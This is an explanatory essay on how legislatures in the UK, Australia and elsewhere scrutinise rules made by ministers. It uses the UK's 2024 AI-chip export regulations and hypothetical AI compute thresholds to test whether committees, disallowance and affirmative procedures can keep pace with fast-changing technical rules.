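# Whether legislatures scrutinise fast-changing technical rules made by ministers, and whether they could do so for AI thresholds

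## Rules made by ministers and how a legislature can check them

Many Acts give a minister or a government agency the power to write further rules, which might set the level of a fee, the rate of a benefit, or the list of goods that firms need a licence to export. Lawyers call these rules delegated or secondary legislation. The Act that grants the power is the parent Act, and a single piece of delegated legislation is an instrument. In the United Kingdom it is usually a statutory instrument, in Australia a legislative instrument, and in the United States an agency rule. Delegated legislation makes up most of the UK's general public law, according to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament.

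A legislature that lets ministers make rules usually keeps some right to see those rules, debate them and strike them down. People have argued for about a century over how useful that right is. Lawmakers are now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) with numbers and definitions that may need changing several times a year, and a check that developed around slower-changing subjects may not keep up.

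### Why Acts leave detail to ministers

The oldest reason for letting ministers make rules is the volume of detail. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, a House of Lords committee that reads bills for the powers they would give to ministers, argued in its first report in 1993 that Parliament could not scrutinise all the detail in instruments if it were put in Acts, and that a new Act for every change would place "impossible burdens on Parliament". The committee quoted this argument again in *Democracy Denied?* (2021). Legislators also rarely have the technical knowledge that a department's specialists have, and Acts that contained all the technical detail would be longer and harder to read.

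Delegated powers also let ministers update rules quickly. The UK government's list of proper uses for these powers, which the House of Lords Constitution Committee reproduced in *The Legislative Process* (2018), includes detail that may need frequent updating. A minister can generally use the same power many times. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law, a research institute, told the committee that this lets rules keep up with events without Parliament reopening the Act, but warned that ministers should not use the power to make new policy.

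When ministers make law by statutory instrument, the public loses most of the scrutiny that an Act has to survive. A bill gets a general debate, line-by-line examination and further chances for amendment in one House, then the same in the other, and its text passes between them until they agree. An instrument gets at most one debate in each House, and with a few exceptions neither House can amend it. Parliament can partly make up for this by drawing the power narrowly and requiring a check each time a minister uses it. But a government with a big majority can generally get Parliament to grant the powers it wants, as Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior legal official, said in remarks quoted by the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee.

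Policy is usually meant to go in the Act and detail in the instrument. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, told the Constitution Committee that this line is difficult to draw in general terms. A change to a number, for example, can be routine or a major policy choice. Baroness Smith of Basildon, then Labour's leader in the Lords, put the uprating of fees and other figures among the "minor, technical and mundane matters" that suit delegated legislation. In 2015, ministers proposed regulations on tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes, that changed little except income thresholds and rates. The government had called the measure "a major plank" of its fiscal and economic strategy.

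A compute threshold places legal duties on AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But they care about what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ that just catches that ability today would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ within two years to keep catching it. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because more models of no special concern cross a fixed threshold, and a regulator may then want to raise it. Lawmakers can instead describe in words what a system must be able to do before duties apply (a capability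 definition), but that wording also becomes outdated as new abilities appear. Each change to a threshold or definition, however technical, affects which companies the law binds.

### One instrument from start to finish

UK ministers have already used this system to make a numerical rule about AI hardware, in *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Like every instrument, these regulations depend on powers that Parliament granted in an Act, in this case mainly the Export Control Act 2002.

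While such a power is still a clause in a bill, Parliament also decides what check will apply each time a minister uses it. The department responsible for the bill writes a memorandum justifying each power and its level of parliamentary control, and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee reports on it before the Lords go through the bill line by line. The House of Commons has no equivalent committee. *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), on the Crime and Policing Bill, covers a clause that would let the Secretary of State change a single number, the maximum length of a closure order, which shuts premises linked to disorder. That maximum is set in an Act, so this is a Henry VIII power, which lets a minister amend an Act by delegated legislation. Ministers needed no such power for the chip limit because they put it in an earlier instrument, the Export Control Order 2008. It therefore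 matters from the start of drafting whether a number goes in an Act or in an instrument.

A minister signed the regulations into law on 7 March 2024. The part that holds the technical detail, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, added controls on chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and have a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. That score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In the drafters' example, two processors on one chip, each running 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, score 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400, which is above the limit. The limit applies to a chip's speed, while a compute threshold applies to the total computation that goes into a model, but the two have similar purposes. An official notice from 2025, reproduced in Chamber International's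 *TE 2025/06* (2025), described the targeted chips as "most suitable for AI training".

On 11 March the Department for Business and Trade laid the regulations, meaning it formally presented them to both Houses (other parliaments call this tabling). In the department's accompanying *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a minister, Nusrat Ghani, and a named senior official each confirmed that the explanation met the required standard. By convention, a department leaves at least 21 days between laying such an instrument and bringing it into force. The limit took effect on 1 April, exactly 21 days after the department laid the regulations.

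Two committees scrutinised the regulations. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, made up of members of the Lords, examines the policy effects of an instrument. It considered the regulations on 26 March and made no comment. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, drawn from both Houses, checks whether the minister had the power to make the rule and whether the drafting is sound, but not whether the policy is right. It considered them on 8 May, more than five weeks after exporters had to start complying.

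Parliament had made this power subject to the negative procedure, under which an instrument stands unless a chamber votes it down within a fixed period, 40 days in the UK. Either House can do this alone. The motion is called a prayer because it formally asks the monarch to annul the instrument; Australia and New Zealand call this kind of cancellation disallowance. The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (between sessions), and any adjournment of both Houses for more than four days. UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the official log of the instrument's passage, gives 7 May as the day the procedure concluded. The Easter break had extended the 40 days to 57 calendar days. The log records no debate or vote, and the Joint Committee considered the regulations one day after the period for annulling them ended.

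That order of events can vary. The official notice *NTE 2025/13* (2025) records that the department amended the entry's technical parameters in May 2025. The department moved the entry to a different control list that December, and UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows that both committees finished before the regulations took effect.

If a mistake is found after a negative instrument is in force, the minister can replace the instrument with a new one, so Parliament does not need to defeat it. One purpose of the 2024 regulations was to correct an error in a 2023 instrument.

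### When the legislature has to say yes

Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument cannot take effect, or cannot remain in force, unless the legislature approves it. In the usual UK form, the minister lays a draft and may sign it into law only after both Houses have agreed. In the Commons, a temporary committee of MPs normally debates the draft and the whole House then votes. The Hansard Society says the process takes four to six weeks. Under *Delegated legislation and other matters*, a chapter of the House of Lords' procedural handbook, a minister cannot ask the Lords to approve most such instruments until the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments has reported. The legal check that came too late for the chip limit would therefore have come before the Lords voted. Until a minister signs the draft, the department can withdraw it, correct it and lay it again.

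The made affirmative procedure is for urgent cases. The minister signs the instrument, which can become law at once but lapses unless the legislature approves it within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. UK sanctions against Russia use this procedure. For example, ministers made one set of amending regulations on 22 April 2025 and laid them before Parliament the next day (UK Parliament, *Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

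In practice, the procedures differ in what happens if nobody acts. A negative instrument stands by default, so its opponents have to find time for a debate, and the government controls most of the debating time in the Commons. An affirmative instrument fails without approval, so the government has to find the time and send a minister to explain the rule. There are many variations. Some Acts require approval for the first use of a power and only the negative procedure afterwards, which the Constitution Committee criticised because a later use could make larger changes than the first. A few require a longer "super-affirmative" process, in which ministers consult and committees can recommend changes before the final draft. In Wales, the *Legislation (Procedure, Publication and Repeals) (Wales) Act 2025* (2025) uses different names: the approval procedure (draft affirmative), the confirmation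 procedure (made affirmative) and the annulment procedure (negative).

### Who holds the votes

In the Westminster pattern, which the UK shares with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, ministers sit in the legislature and their party or coalition usually controls the lower house. In most of these countries a single chamber can cancel a rule with one vote, but most members of the lower house are usually the minister's own colleagues. The House of Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979. Upper houses can be freer. Governments usually lack a majority in the Australian Senate, and they lack one in the House of Lords too, though the unelected Lords hold back by convention. In the United States the president and the agencies stand outside Congress, and the president's opponents may well control one or both chambers. But to cancel a rule Congress has to pass a law, usually against the wishes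 of the president whose agency wrote the rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the House and the Senate must both pass a joint resolution, and then either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

### Four tests of scrutiny

A formal procedure does not show that anyone scrutinised a rule. Better evidence is whether the legislature received the rule, whether someone able to judge its content read it, whether an objection could change it, and whether all this happened while the rule still mattered.

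A legislature's receipt of a rule is the easiest step to verify, but it is the weakest evidence of scrutiny. The legislature received the chip regulations within four days of their signature. The House of Lords handbook lists some instruments that ministers lay before Parliament only for information, with no procedure for objecting, and others that they do not lay at all.

It is harder to judge from outside how well an instrument was read. A lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff could catch a wrong cross-reference in the chip entry, but would not be responsible for asking whether 6,000 was the right number. The Lords committee could have asked, but an outsider cannot tell whether it made "no comment" because members found the figure sensible or because they had nothing to measure it against. In the Commons, no committee has the job of reading every instrument for its policy. MPs have little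 reason to volunteer, as the Hansard Society (2021) argued in an article quoting the Labour MP Angela Eagle, who called sitting on a statutory instrument committee "pretty bloody boring".

Opinion is divided on whether an objection can change a rule. Formally, a House must accept or reject an instrument as a whole, so one that preferred a figure of 5,000 to 6,000 could only throw out the entire instrument. The Constitution Committee concluded that without a real risk of defeat or any power to amend, Parliament was doing little more than "rubber-stamping". But a joint committee of both Houses argued in 2006 that the power to reject gives "purpose and leverage" to the committees that read instruments, and a minister who wants to avoid trouble can withdraw a draft or promise a correction (an undertaking). If that is right, a count of lost votes understates what scrutiny achieves, and the better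 evidence is how often ministers rewrite rules after a committee complains. Some legislators want a formal option between accepting and rejecting an instrument. One member of the Lords has introduced the *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill*, under which the Commons could ask a minister to reconsider a draft, and the minister would have 40 days to withdraw it or lay it again, changed or unchanged.

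Timing can undo the other three. In 2016 the Joint Committee found a drafting error in regulations on who qualifies for housing and homelessness help, a fortnight after they had come into force. Garden Court Chambers, a set of barristers, cited the case to the Constitution Committee as an example of a check that worked too late. Such a delay does fairly little harm if a rule will stand for ten years, because the corrected version applies for nearly all of that time. But if a minister replaces a number every few months, a committee may finish examining one figure shortly before the next arrives, and a House may vote to cancel a limit that no longer applies.

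## Which rules reach the legislature and which do not

A committee can read a rule, and a chamber can vote on it, only after a minister or agency has presented it to the legislature. Most instruments are presented, but some have a legal exemption that stops either House from cancelling them. Other rules are never presented, because officials have put them in guidance, a notice or a document on a website.

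### The duty to lay or table

In the UK, the parent Act determines whether a minister must lay an instrument before Parliament, and under which procedure. If it does require laying, the Statutory Instruments Act 1946 says the department must lay a copy before each House before the instrument takes effect. If the rule is too urgent for that, the department can bring it into force first, but it must immediately notify the Speakers of both Houses and explain why. The 1946 Act does not make an instrument lapse if the department never lays it.

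The department left 21 days before the chip limit took effect, which is more than this duty requires. The 21 days are a convention that gives the people affected time to prepare and members time to object. Committees expect a department that leaves less time to justify this in the explanatory memorandum, but the instrument is still valid. Even a minister who keeps exactly to the convention brings the rule into force about halfway through the 40 days for objecting.

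The Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation Act 2003* (2019) applies one set of rules to nearly all Australian federal instruments. Once a legislative instrument is on the register, the official database of federal law, the government has six sitting days to table it in each House. If the government misses the deadline, the instrument stops having effect immediately, the law it replaced may come back into force, and the rule-maker must generally wait six months before making another that is the same in substance, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's public guide, *Repeal, Disallowance and Sunsetting*. If a federal agency forgot to table a new compute threshold, the old threshold might therefore return, and the agency might be unable to reissue the new one for half a year. The state of Queensland has a similar rule, under which an instrument lapses unless the government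 tables it within 14 sitting days, according to the Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *6.14 Tabling and disallowance*.

Australia's timetable for parliamentary scrutiny starts only when the government registers an instrument. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes 21 listings under Australia's United Nations sanctions laws that the government did not register until 2021, although it had made some of them as early as 2001. An instrument generally cannot impose liabilities on people for anything they did before its registration, so the listings appear to have had no force against the people they disadvantaged until they were registered. That rule protected individuals but did not bring the listings to Parliament's attention. American agencies must send their rules to Congress, but they have also failed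 to report some of them.

### Instruments that a chamber can read but not cancel

The explanatory statements for the same 21 listings also wrongly described them as exempt from disallowance, and the foreign minister accepted the error after the Senate committee questioned it. Australian ministers still register and table exempt instruments, but neither House can strike them down. In 2024 the committee examined 1,500 instruments, of which 221 (15%) were exempt, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It judged that 97 of these exemptions (44%) did not meet its expectations, compared with 39% in 2023.

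Some exemptions are in the parent Act, and the Legislation Act itself exempts instruments that set up or run schemes between the federal and state governments. The government can also create exemptions by regulation. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* (2026) exempts four broad classes:

- instruments that cannot start until one or both Houses approve them
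- ministers' directions to any person or body
- instruments about superannuation (pension savings), other than regulations
- instruments made under the annual Acts that authorise government spending

A further list has 30 entries, which include airspace rules, customs tariff concessions and many migration instruments.

There is a reasonable case for several of these exemptions. If a House has to approve an instrument before it takes effect, Parliament already has more control than disallowance would give it. An agreement between several governments would be hard to maintain if one chamber of one parliament could undo part of it. An importer who has planned around a tariff concession would suffer if senators withdrew it weeks later. The legal scholar Lorne Neudorf accepts in *Delegated Legislation and Democracy* (2021) that disallowance may be inappropriate for internal matters, such as an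 instrument that directs the public service.

Neudorf, who later became the Senate committee's legal adviser, objects that the Legislation Act lets the government exempt its own rules from disallowance without giving a reason. He also argues that the need for speed doesn't justify an exemption, because disallowance happens after a rule is in force, so a minister can act immediately and Parliament can check the result later. His argument applies equally to an AI threshold that has to change quickly. But disallowance makes the law less certain. Members of either House have 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow a rule, and a notice can extend the period by another 15. If an agency changed a threshold every few months, companies might seldom have a figure that was safe from disallowance.

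The figure of 97 depends on how the committee applies its principles. The committee lists every instrument that relies on one of the four broad classes, whatever its content. It also lists those that override an Act, restrict individual rights, can lead to prison or large fines, or spend public money. Read literally, these criteria cover even an instrument that Parliament must approve before it starts. The total therefore counts exemptions that break the committee's principle that exemptions should be exceptional, some of which may do little harm.

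The committee opened an inquiry into exemptions in April 2020. Nearly 20% of instruments had been exempt the year before, and ministers were starting to exempt pandemic rules too. The committee could not then examine exempt instruments under the Senate's standing orders, its permanent rules of procedure. In its final report, in March 2021, the committee urged the government to put every exemption in an Act, repeal the 2015 regulation and explain the exceptional circumstances behind each exemption. The government rejected one of the 11 recommendations and "noted" the other ten, citing a coming review of the Legislation Act. The regulation was still in force in January 2026.

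On 16 June 2021, the Senate adopted all three recommendations addressed to it. The Senate committee's *Resolutions relating to oversight of delegated legislation* reproduces the text. Senators resolved that exemptions would be justified only "in rare cases". They also ordered the Attorney-General to table the reasons for every exemption in the regulation. The Attorney-General did so that August, but the committee did not accept many of the reasons. The third change, to standing order 23, let the committee examine exempt instruments and report on whether each exemption was appropriate.

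These changes gave Parliament more information about exemptions without clearly reducing them. The exempt share of instruments fell to 12.9% in 2021, the lowest since at least 2013, but it was 15%, on a slightly different count, in both 2023 and 2024. The committee found that ministers were sometimes slow to answer its questions about exempt instruments. One lengthy instrument had only one page of explanation. Because no senator could move to disallow it, the committee could only draw the problem to the Senate's attention. This supports the argument that committees get their leverage from a chamber's power to reject instruments.

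### Guidance, directions and notices

Ministers can also influence behaviour without making an instrument. Much of what they publish is guidance that helps people understand the law. An Act may also require people to "have regard to" guidance, or to obey it. People who must have regard to guidance can still depart from it, but the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee argued that they will normally be expected to follow it unless they have cogent reasons not to.

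Officials can write guidance in plain language, add worked examples and correct it quickly. A reader with good reasons can also decide that it does not fit the case, as the Hansard Society's *What is the aim of parliamentary scrutiny of delegated legislation* points out, quoting the same committee. That flexibility would suit advice on how a developer should estimate the computation used to train a model, but not the threshold itself, because a company cannot treat a legal duty as optional.

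Part of a rule can escape parliamentary scrutiny when officials put it in guidance. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, in *Government by Diktat* (2021), criticised pandemic regulations that left the meaning of "critical worker" to guidance, and suggested that the Lords ask for a definition in the regulations, where Parliament could scrutinise it. The same could happen to a capability definition for AI if regulations imposed duties on developers of "dangerous" models but left the meaning of "dangerous" to guidance. Regulations on burning heather and grass depended on guidance that did not exist even in draft when the committee examined them. *Peers raise concerns over Government curbing of parliamentary scrutiny*, in Local Government Lawyer, reported that peers on a Lords committee also asked departments to publish important guidance when they lay the instrument and to put key definitions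 in the legislation.

Guidance can also make the law look stricter or looser than it is. During the first lockdown, official guidance allowed people in England only one form of exercise a day, but the regulations contained no such limit. The committee found that guidance on releasing pheasants and partridges near protected sites was less strict than the order it accompanied. Ministers have not defended guidance as a way to make law. The Lord President, who chaired the cabinet committee on legislation, agreed that "guidance is guidance, and the law is the law". The dispute is about whether departments follow that principle.

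Ministers can avoid parliamentary scrutiny by calling their rules something else. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee listed bills that let ministers make binding rules by "determination", "direction", "protocol" and "public notice". One bill would have let a minister set a levy on local housing authorities by determination, with no parliamentary procedure. A customs bill relied heavily on public notices, which the Treasury defended by saying they would cover only technical or administrative matters. The committee was not persuaded, because the bill also let ministers do by regulation anything they could do by notice, which implied that some notices would be important. A department could also describe a compute threshold as technical, although the number determines which companies have legal duties.

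Departments have also argued that consultation makes parliamentary scrutiny unnecessary. The committee answered that the two have different aims. Consulting AI developers, for example, might show that a threshold is hard to measure, but it would not give a legislature any say in who should be bound by that threshold.

Criticism can move these rules back to Parliament if it comes while the power to make them is still a clause in a bill. After the committee objected to mandatory guidance in the 2018 Ivory Bill, the government accepted that almost all the legal requirements belonged in delegated legislation. On a bill about the use of force in mental health units, ministers kept the guidance but promised to lay it before Parliament. Once an Act allows a minister to make rules by notice, Parliament has no routine occasion to look at each notice.

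### When the parent Act chooses the label

Australian law has a category, the notifiable instrument, for documents that the public should see but Parliament need not scrutinise. The government publishes these instruments on the register but does not table them for disallowance, and they do not expire automatically after ten years as most legislative instruments do. This is sensible for an approved form or a notice of the day a treaty takes effect, because tabling every such document would add to committees' paperwork and give them little to examine.

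A drafter can make almost any rule a notifiable instrument. An Australian instrument normally counts as legislative if it changes the content of the law and affects people's rights or obligations. But if an Act gives a power to do something "by notifiable instrument", the instrument is notifiable whatever it contains. Two Acts could therefore let an agency set the same compute threshold, with the same effect on the same companies, and Parliament could cancel only the one made as a legislative instrument. In 2021 the Senate committee asked the government to make clear that notifiable instruments must not be legislative in character. This was one of the recommendations the government merely noted.

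The choice between legislative and notifiable instruments is still disputed. In November 2025 the Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which examines bills before they become law, unanimously questioned the use of notifiable instruments in an environment bill. Its chair, an opposition senator, publicised the findings in Smith (2025), *Unanimous Scrutiny Committee Report Raises Significant Concerns with Environment Protection Reform Bill*. The committee also asked why the bill itself could not contain the core environmental standards, since environmental concerns stay relatively constant. That argument would be weaker for an AI threshold, which has to change. The objection to notifiable instruments would still apply, because an agency can change a legislative instrument just as often.

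The 2015 regulation removes some instruments from the legislative category altogether, including any that approves "a manner or method of doing an act" and has no wider effect. An agency might rely on this entry to approve a method for counting training computation. But the method could decide whether a model crosses the threshold, for example by including or leaving out the computation used to generate training data, so the agency's lawyers would have to judge whether the instrument had a wider effect.

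### Rules that point to another document

A drafter can also keep a rule short by referring to a document that someone else maintains, instead of copying in what may be hundreds of pages. Engineers and standards bodies often understand a subject better than a department does, and companies may already follow their standards. But if the reference covers the document "as amended from time to time", its owner can change people's legal duties without a new instrument.

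Australia's Legislation Act limits when an instrument can adopt another document as it changes over time. An instrument can adopt an Act or a disallowable instrument in this way, since Parliament can scrutinise changes to both. It can adopt most other documents only in a version that existed at or before the time the instrument took effect, unless the parent Act allows more. In 2018 the government made regulations that referred to procedures for managing salt in the Murray–Darling river system, and the Senate committee raised concerns about them. The minister responded by having Parliament amend the Water Act to remove any doubt that the regulations could adopt the procedures as they changed. Later versions could then take effect without further approval. People also need to be able to read the law they must obey, and in 2024 the committee raised concerns ten times about whether the public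 could freely access and use instruments or the documents they adopted.

Suppose an Act requires developers to report any AI model trained with more computation than a limit set in regulations, and allows the regulations to adopt outside documents as they change. The regulations set the limit as "the figure published on the agency's website from time to time". The figure is 10²⁶ FLOP in January. In April the agency lowers it to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company with a model trained on 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP must start reporting. The agency has not amended the regulations, so it has nothing to register or table. The period for disallowing the original regulations may have ended long ago, and senators cannot move to disallow a change to a web page. Without the permission in the Act, the default rule would have kept the limit at the January figure despite the April change.

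The agency could defend publishing the number on a web page because Parliament authorised it, the agency's staff know the subject, and companies have a single page to check. If the number were in the regulations, the agency would have to draft and explain an amendment to change it, and risk a vote. In the UK it would normally also have to wait 21 days under the negative procedure. In Australia an amendment to a legislative instrument is itself a legislative instrument and can take effect the day after registration, so using a web page would spare the agency some work and the risk of defeat, but very little waiting.

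## Committees that read the rules

Most members of the legislature never open the instruments that ministers lay. They leave the reading to a committee, whose staff go through each instrument and pick out the few that members should discuss. The committees in the UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Scotland mostly do technical scrutiny, which means checking that the minister had the power to make the rule, that the drafting is clear and that the accompanying explanation is adequate.

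In technical scrutiny, these committees check whether a rule is within the minister's powers and clearly drafted, but not whether its engineering numbers are right. If a minister set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the committees would ask whether the Act allowed this and whether a developer could tell from the text which computation to count. They would not assess whether models just below the threshold are safe enough to leave alone.

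This narrow remit helps members of rival parties work together. The Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee said in a March 2026 report for its successors that members could generally agree unanimously because they kept to legal questions, and that this made their scrutiny stronger. The Australian Senate's committee has three government and three non-government senators, and would probably often split if it had to vote on policy. But the narrow remit also means that a well-drafted rule with a badly chosen number can pass without comment.

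### The legal check in the UK

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments has seven MPs and seven peers and usually meets weekly when Parliament is sitting. It reads almost every general statutory instrument, including those that ministers do not have to lay before Parliament, but skips local instruments that need no laying, such as temporary flying restrictions at a single site. When its lawyers have doubts about an instrument, they question the department. The committee can then draw the "special attention" of both Houses to the instrument, and it publishes the department's answer with its report. The report is a warning and does not stop or change the instrument.

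The committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 parliamentary session and reported 138 of them, about 10%, according to its own review, *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. It reported 15 on more than one ground. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Ground for reporting | Times used, 2024–26 | How it could arise with a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow proper legislative practice | 52 | The department gives developers three days' notice of a new figure and no reason for the hurry |
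| Defective drafting | 49 | 10²⁵ loses its superscript and appears as 1025 |
| Meaning needs explaining | 26 | The text leaves unclear whether computation used to retrain a finished model counts |
| Doubt about the power to make the rule | 21 | The Act lets the minister change the figure, but the regulations also add a new duty |
| Unusual or unexpected use of the power | 4 | The minister uses a power to update the figure to set it so high that no model qualifies |
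| Unjustifiable delay | 3 | The department makes the instrument in March and lays it in June |
| Retrospective effect without clear authority | 1 | The new figure applies to models that developers released before it took effect |

The 10% figure is only a rough measure of quality. When the committee asks for an explanation, it may just be passing on a useful detail. Without the 18 instruments that it reported only for that reason, the total falls to 120, or 9%. But neither total includes small, obvious errors that a department could fix with a correction slip, because the committee's lawyers dealt with those by letter.

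The committee reported 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments (36%) and 19 of the Ministry of Justice's 95 (20%), but only 4 of the Treasury's 140 (3%). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would probably write any British compute threshold, had 2 of 33 reported (6%). That is a good record for drafting, but it isn't evidence that the department chooses its numbers well.

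All but one of the 138 reported instruments either followed the negative procedure or had no parliamentary procedure at all. The exception was a draft order on ministers' salaries, which the committee reported for its apparent retrospective effect. Affirmative instruments do not necessarily start out better drafted, because departments routinely send the drafts to the committee's lawyers and can correct mistakes before laying them. In a negative instrument, the lawyers might find a missing superscript only after the rule is in force. The statistics do not show how many drafts departments corrected before laying, so they understate what the lawyers achieve.

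Committee reports also put pressure on departments to improve their checks. After a review covering October 2024 to September 2025, the government told departments to re-examine their quality checks, especially where the committee had repeatedly reported the same fault. In April 2026 the committee asked for a summary of the results. It was still finding a "substantial number" of instruments with defective drafting or poor legislative practice.

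### Policy questions in the House of Lords

The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee considers policy. It can draw an instrument to the attention of the House because the instrument is politically or legally important, or because it raises questions of public policy likely to interest members. It leaves matters within the Joint Committee's remit to that committee. The Lords committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists ten members and five staff: a clerk, three advisers and an operations officer.

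That report shows how the committee approaches policy. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice laid regulations to extend a pilot of special courts, which give some offenders intensive support in place of prison, from four sites to seven. The committee had already complained that the pilot was small and had little extra money. It welcomed the expansion, the newly published statistics and a rise in dedicated funding that was proportionately larger than the rise in sites. But it pointed out that the ministry had not guaranteed the money beyond the next year, and that courts had turned away some cases because there was no suitable accommodation. It asked for more regular data, including on reoffending if the samples were large enough.

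The committee could ask these questions without knowing how to run a court, because it was comparing the ministry's aims with its budget, its evidence and its earlier statements. If it took the same approach to a compute threshold, it would ask how many developers the new figure would bind, what evidence supported it and when the department would review it. The committee has already looked closely at rules for new technology. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* of the 2026–27 session drew special attention to regulations on permits for automated passenger vehicles.

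For most instruments, the committee either says nothing or writes a short description. The Procedure Browser's *Considered by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee*, part of an online database of parliamentary procedure, listed 6,596 completed considerations by June 2026. A companion list, *No comment by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee*, had 3,696 entries (about 56%), including the chip regulations. Another, *Information paragraph provided by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee*, had 1,941 (about 29%), covering instruments that raised no concerns but were substantial enough to describe. The lists stop at slightly different dates in 2026, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that the committee raised concerns about 15% of instruments at most.

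Because the same committee reads instruments from every department, it can spot patterns that someone reading only one instrument would miss. The House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* (2025) says the committee noticed a series of instruments correcting government practices that were, or might have been, unlawful, and called for someone at the centre of government to coordinate such cases. If a department changed a compute threshold four times in a year, each change might look small, but a committee that had read all four would be well placed to notice that together they had doubled the figure.

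The committee depends on information from departments, which often give it too little. Local Government Lawyer reported that peers, in one session report, called departments' failure to provide required impact assessments (estimates of a rule's costs and benefits) a "frequent occurrence". They wanted the senior officials and ministers responsible for secondary legislation to make sure assessments arrived on time. The committee later took up the poor quality of the Home Office's impact information in March 2024 and its poor explanations of immigration rule changes in October 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee* page.

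A recent dispute between the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee and the Home Office shows roughly how much the committee can change without a vote. After the department made an error in changing the immigration rules, the committee examined a power that lets the Home Secretary change how officials apply those rules. In its *Twelfth Report*, the committee objected that the government did not even have to inform Parliament when it used the power, and it wrote to the department. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions*, the department agreed to tell Parliament in future, but the committee still considers the scrutiny "unsatisfactory". Parliament gained no new way to stop such changes.

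### Promises and protective notices in Australia

The Australian Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation checks legislative instruments against 13 principles. Some match the British grounds, such as compliance with the parent Act and clear drafting. The committee goes further than those grounds by asking whether the government adequately consulted the people affected, whether an instrument intrudes too far on personal rights, and whether its content belongs in an Act. It does not judge the policy itself.

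In 2024 the committee examined 1,500 instruments and had concerns about 348 of them (23%), compared with 19% of 1,885 the year before. That looks much worse than the British 10%, but the Australian figure includes:

- 97 instruments whose exemption from disallowance did not meet the committee's expectations
- 125 whose exemption from automatic expiry did not meet them
- 81 that authorised spending or imposed taxes.

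Some instruments appear in more than one group. The committee found substantive technical problems in 160 instruments, or 11%. This is close to the British rate, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two committees apply different tests.

The committee's counts also depend on when it chooses to complain. It complained to agencies about inadequate explanations 103 times in 2023 and only 7 times in 2024. The explanations had not necessarily improved, because the committee had gone back to raising the point only in the most serious cases. Over the same period, complaints to agencies about consultation rose sharply to 55, partly because new guidelines in July 2024 asked for each explanatory statement to summarise what consultation had found. Anyone using these figures to judge whether scrutiny of an AI power is working would need to check whether the committee had changed its practice.

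Staff usually raise a minor problem with the agency first. If that fails, or the problem is serious, the committee writes to the minister. These exchanges can outlast the period for giving notice of a motion to disallow the instrument. The chair may therefore lodge a "protective" notice, which keeps disallowance possible while the minister replies. The committee does not intend to cancel the instrument at that point.

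The chair lodged nine protective notices in 2024, down from 14 in 2023. The committee withdrew eight of the nine by the end of the year, generally after the minister gave a satisfactory answer or promised a change. It withdrew the ninth, on vaping regulations, in 2025. The notices gave ministers a deadline, whether or not they gave way because they feared a Senate vote.

Ministers and agencies made 93 undertakings in 2024, and in 85 of them (91%) they promised only to amend the explanatory statement. In seven they promised to amend or revoke an instrument, which is about one for every 214 instruments examined. The remaining undertaking concerned exemptions, and nobody promised to amend an Act.

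By the end of 2023, ministers and agencies had carried out only 48% of the undertakings they made that year. In August 2024 the committee began publishing a list of undertakings more than 90 days old and writing to those responsible. By the end of 2024, ministers and agencies had carried out 70% of that year's undertakings (65 of 93), although the list was in use for only part of the year. Departments also completed 51 older undertakings. In all, the undertakings completed in 2024 changed 99 explanatory statements, 12 instruments and one Act.

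For many rules, the committee gets the explanation improved but people's legal duties stay the same. Better explanations still help other people judge the rule. In 2024 the committee examined an instrument that let a computer program decide when to demand information or documents about ships and aircraft that might pose a biosecurity risk. The explanatory statement listed safeguards but did not explain how they worked. The committee asked what criteria the program used, how it weighted them, and how officials would find and correct errors.

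After several rounds of letters, the minister explained that the program's rules relied on a scientific assessment of biosecurity risk, and gave examples. The minister also described audits of the program's decisions and a way for affected people to complain. The department added this material to the explanatory statement, where shipping companies and biosecurity scientists could read it, and the committee then cited the statement as an example of best practice. The committee obtained this information without claiming to know whether the criteria measured risk well.

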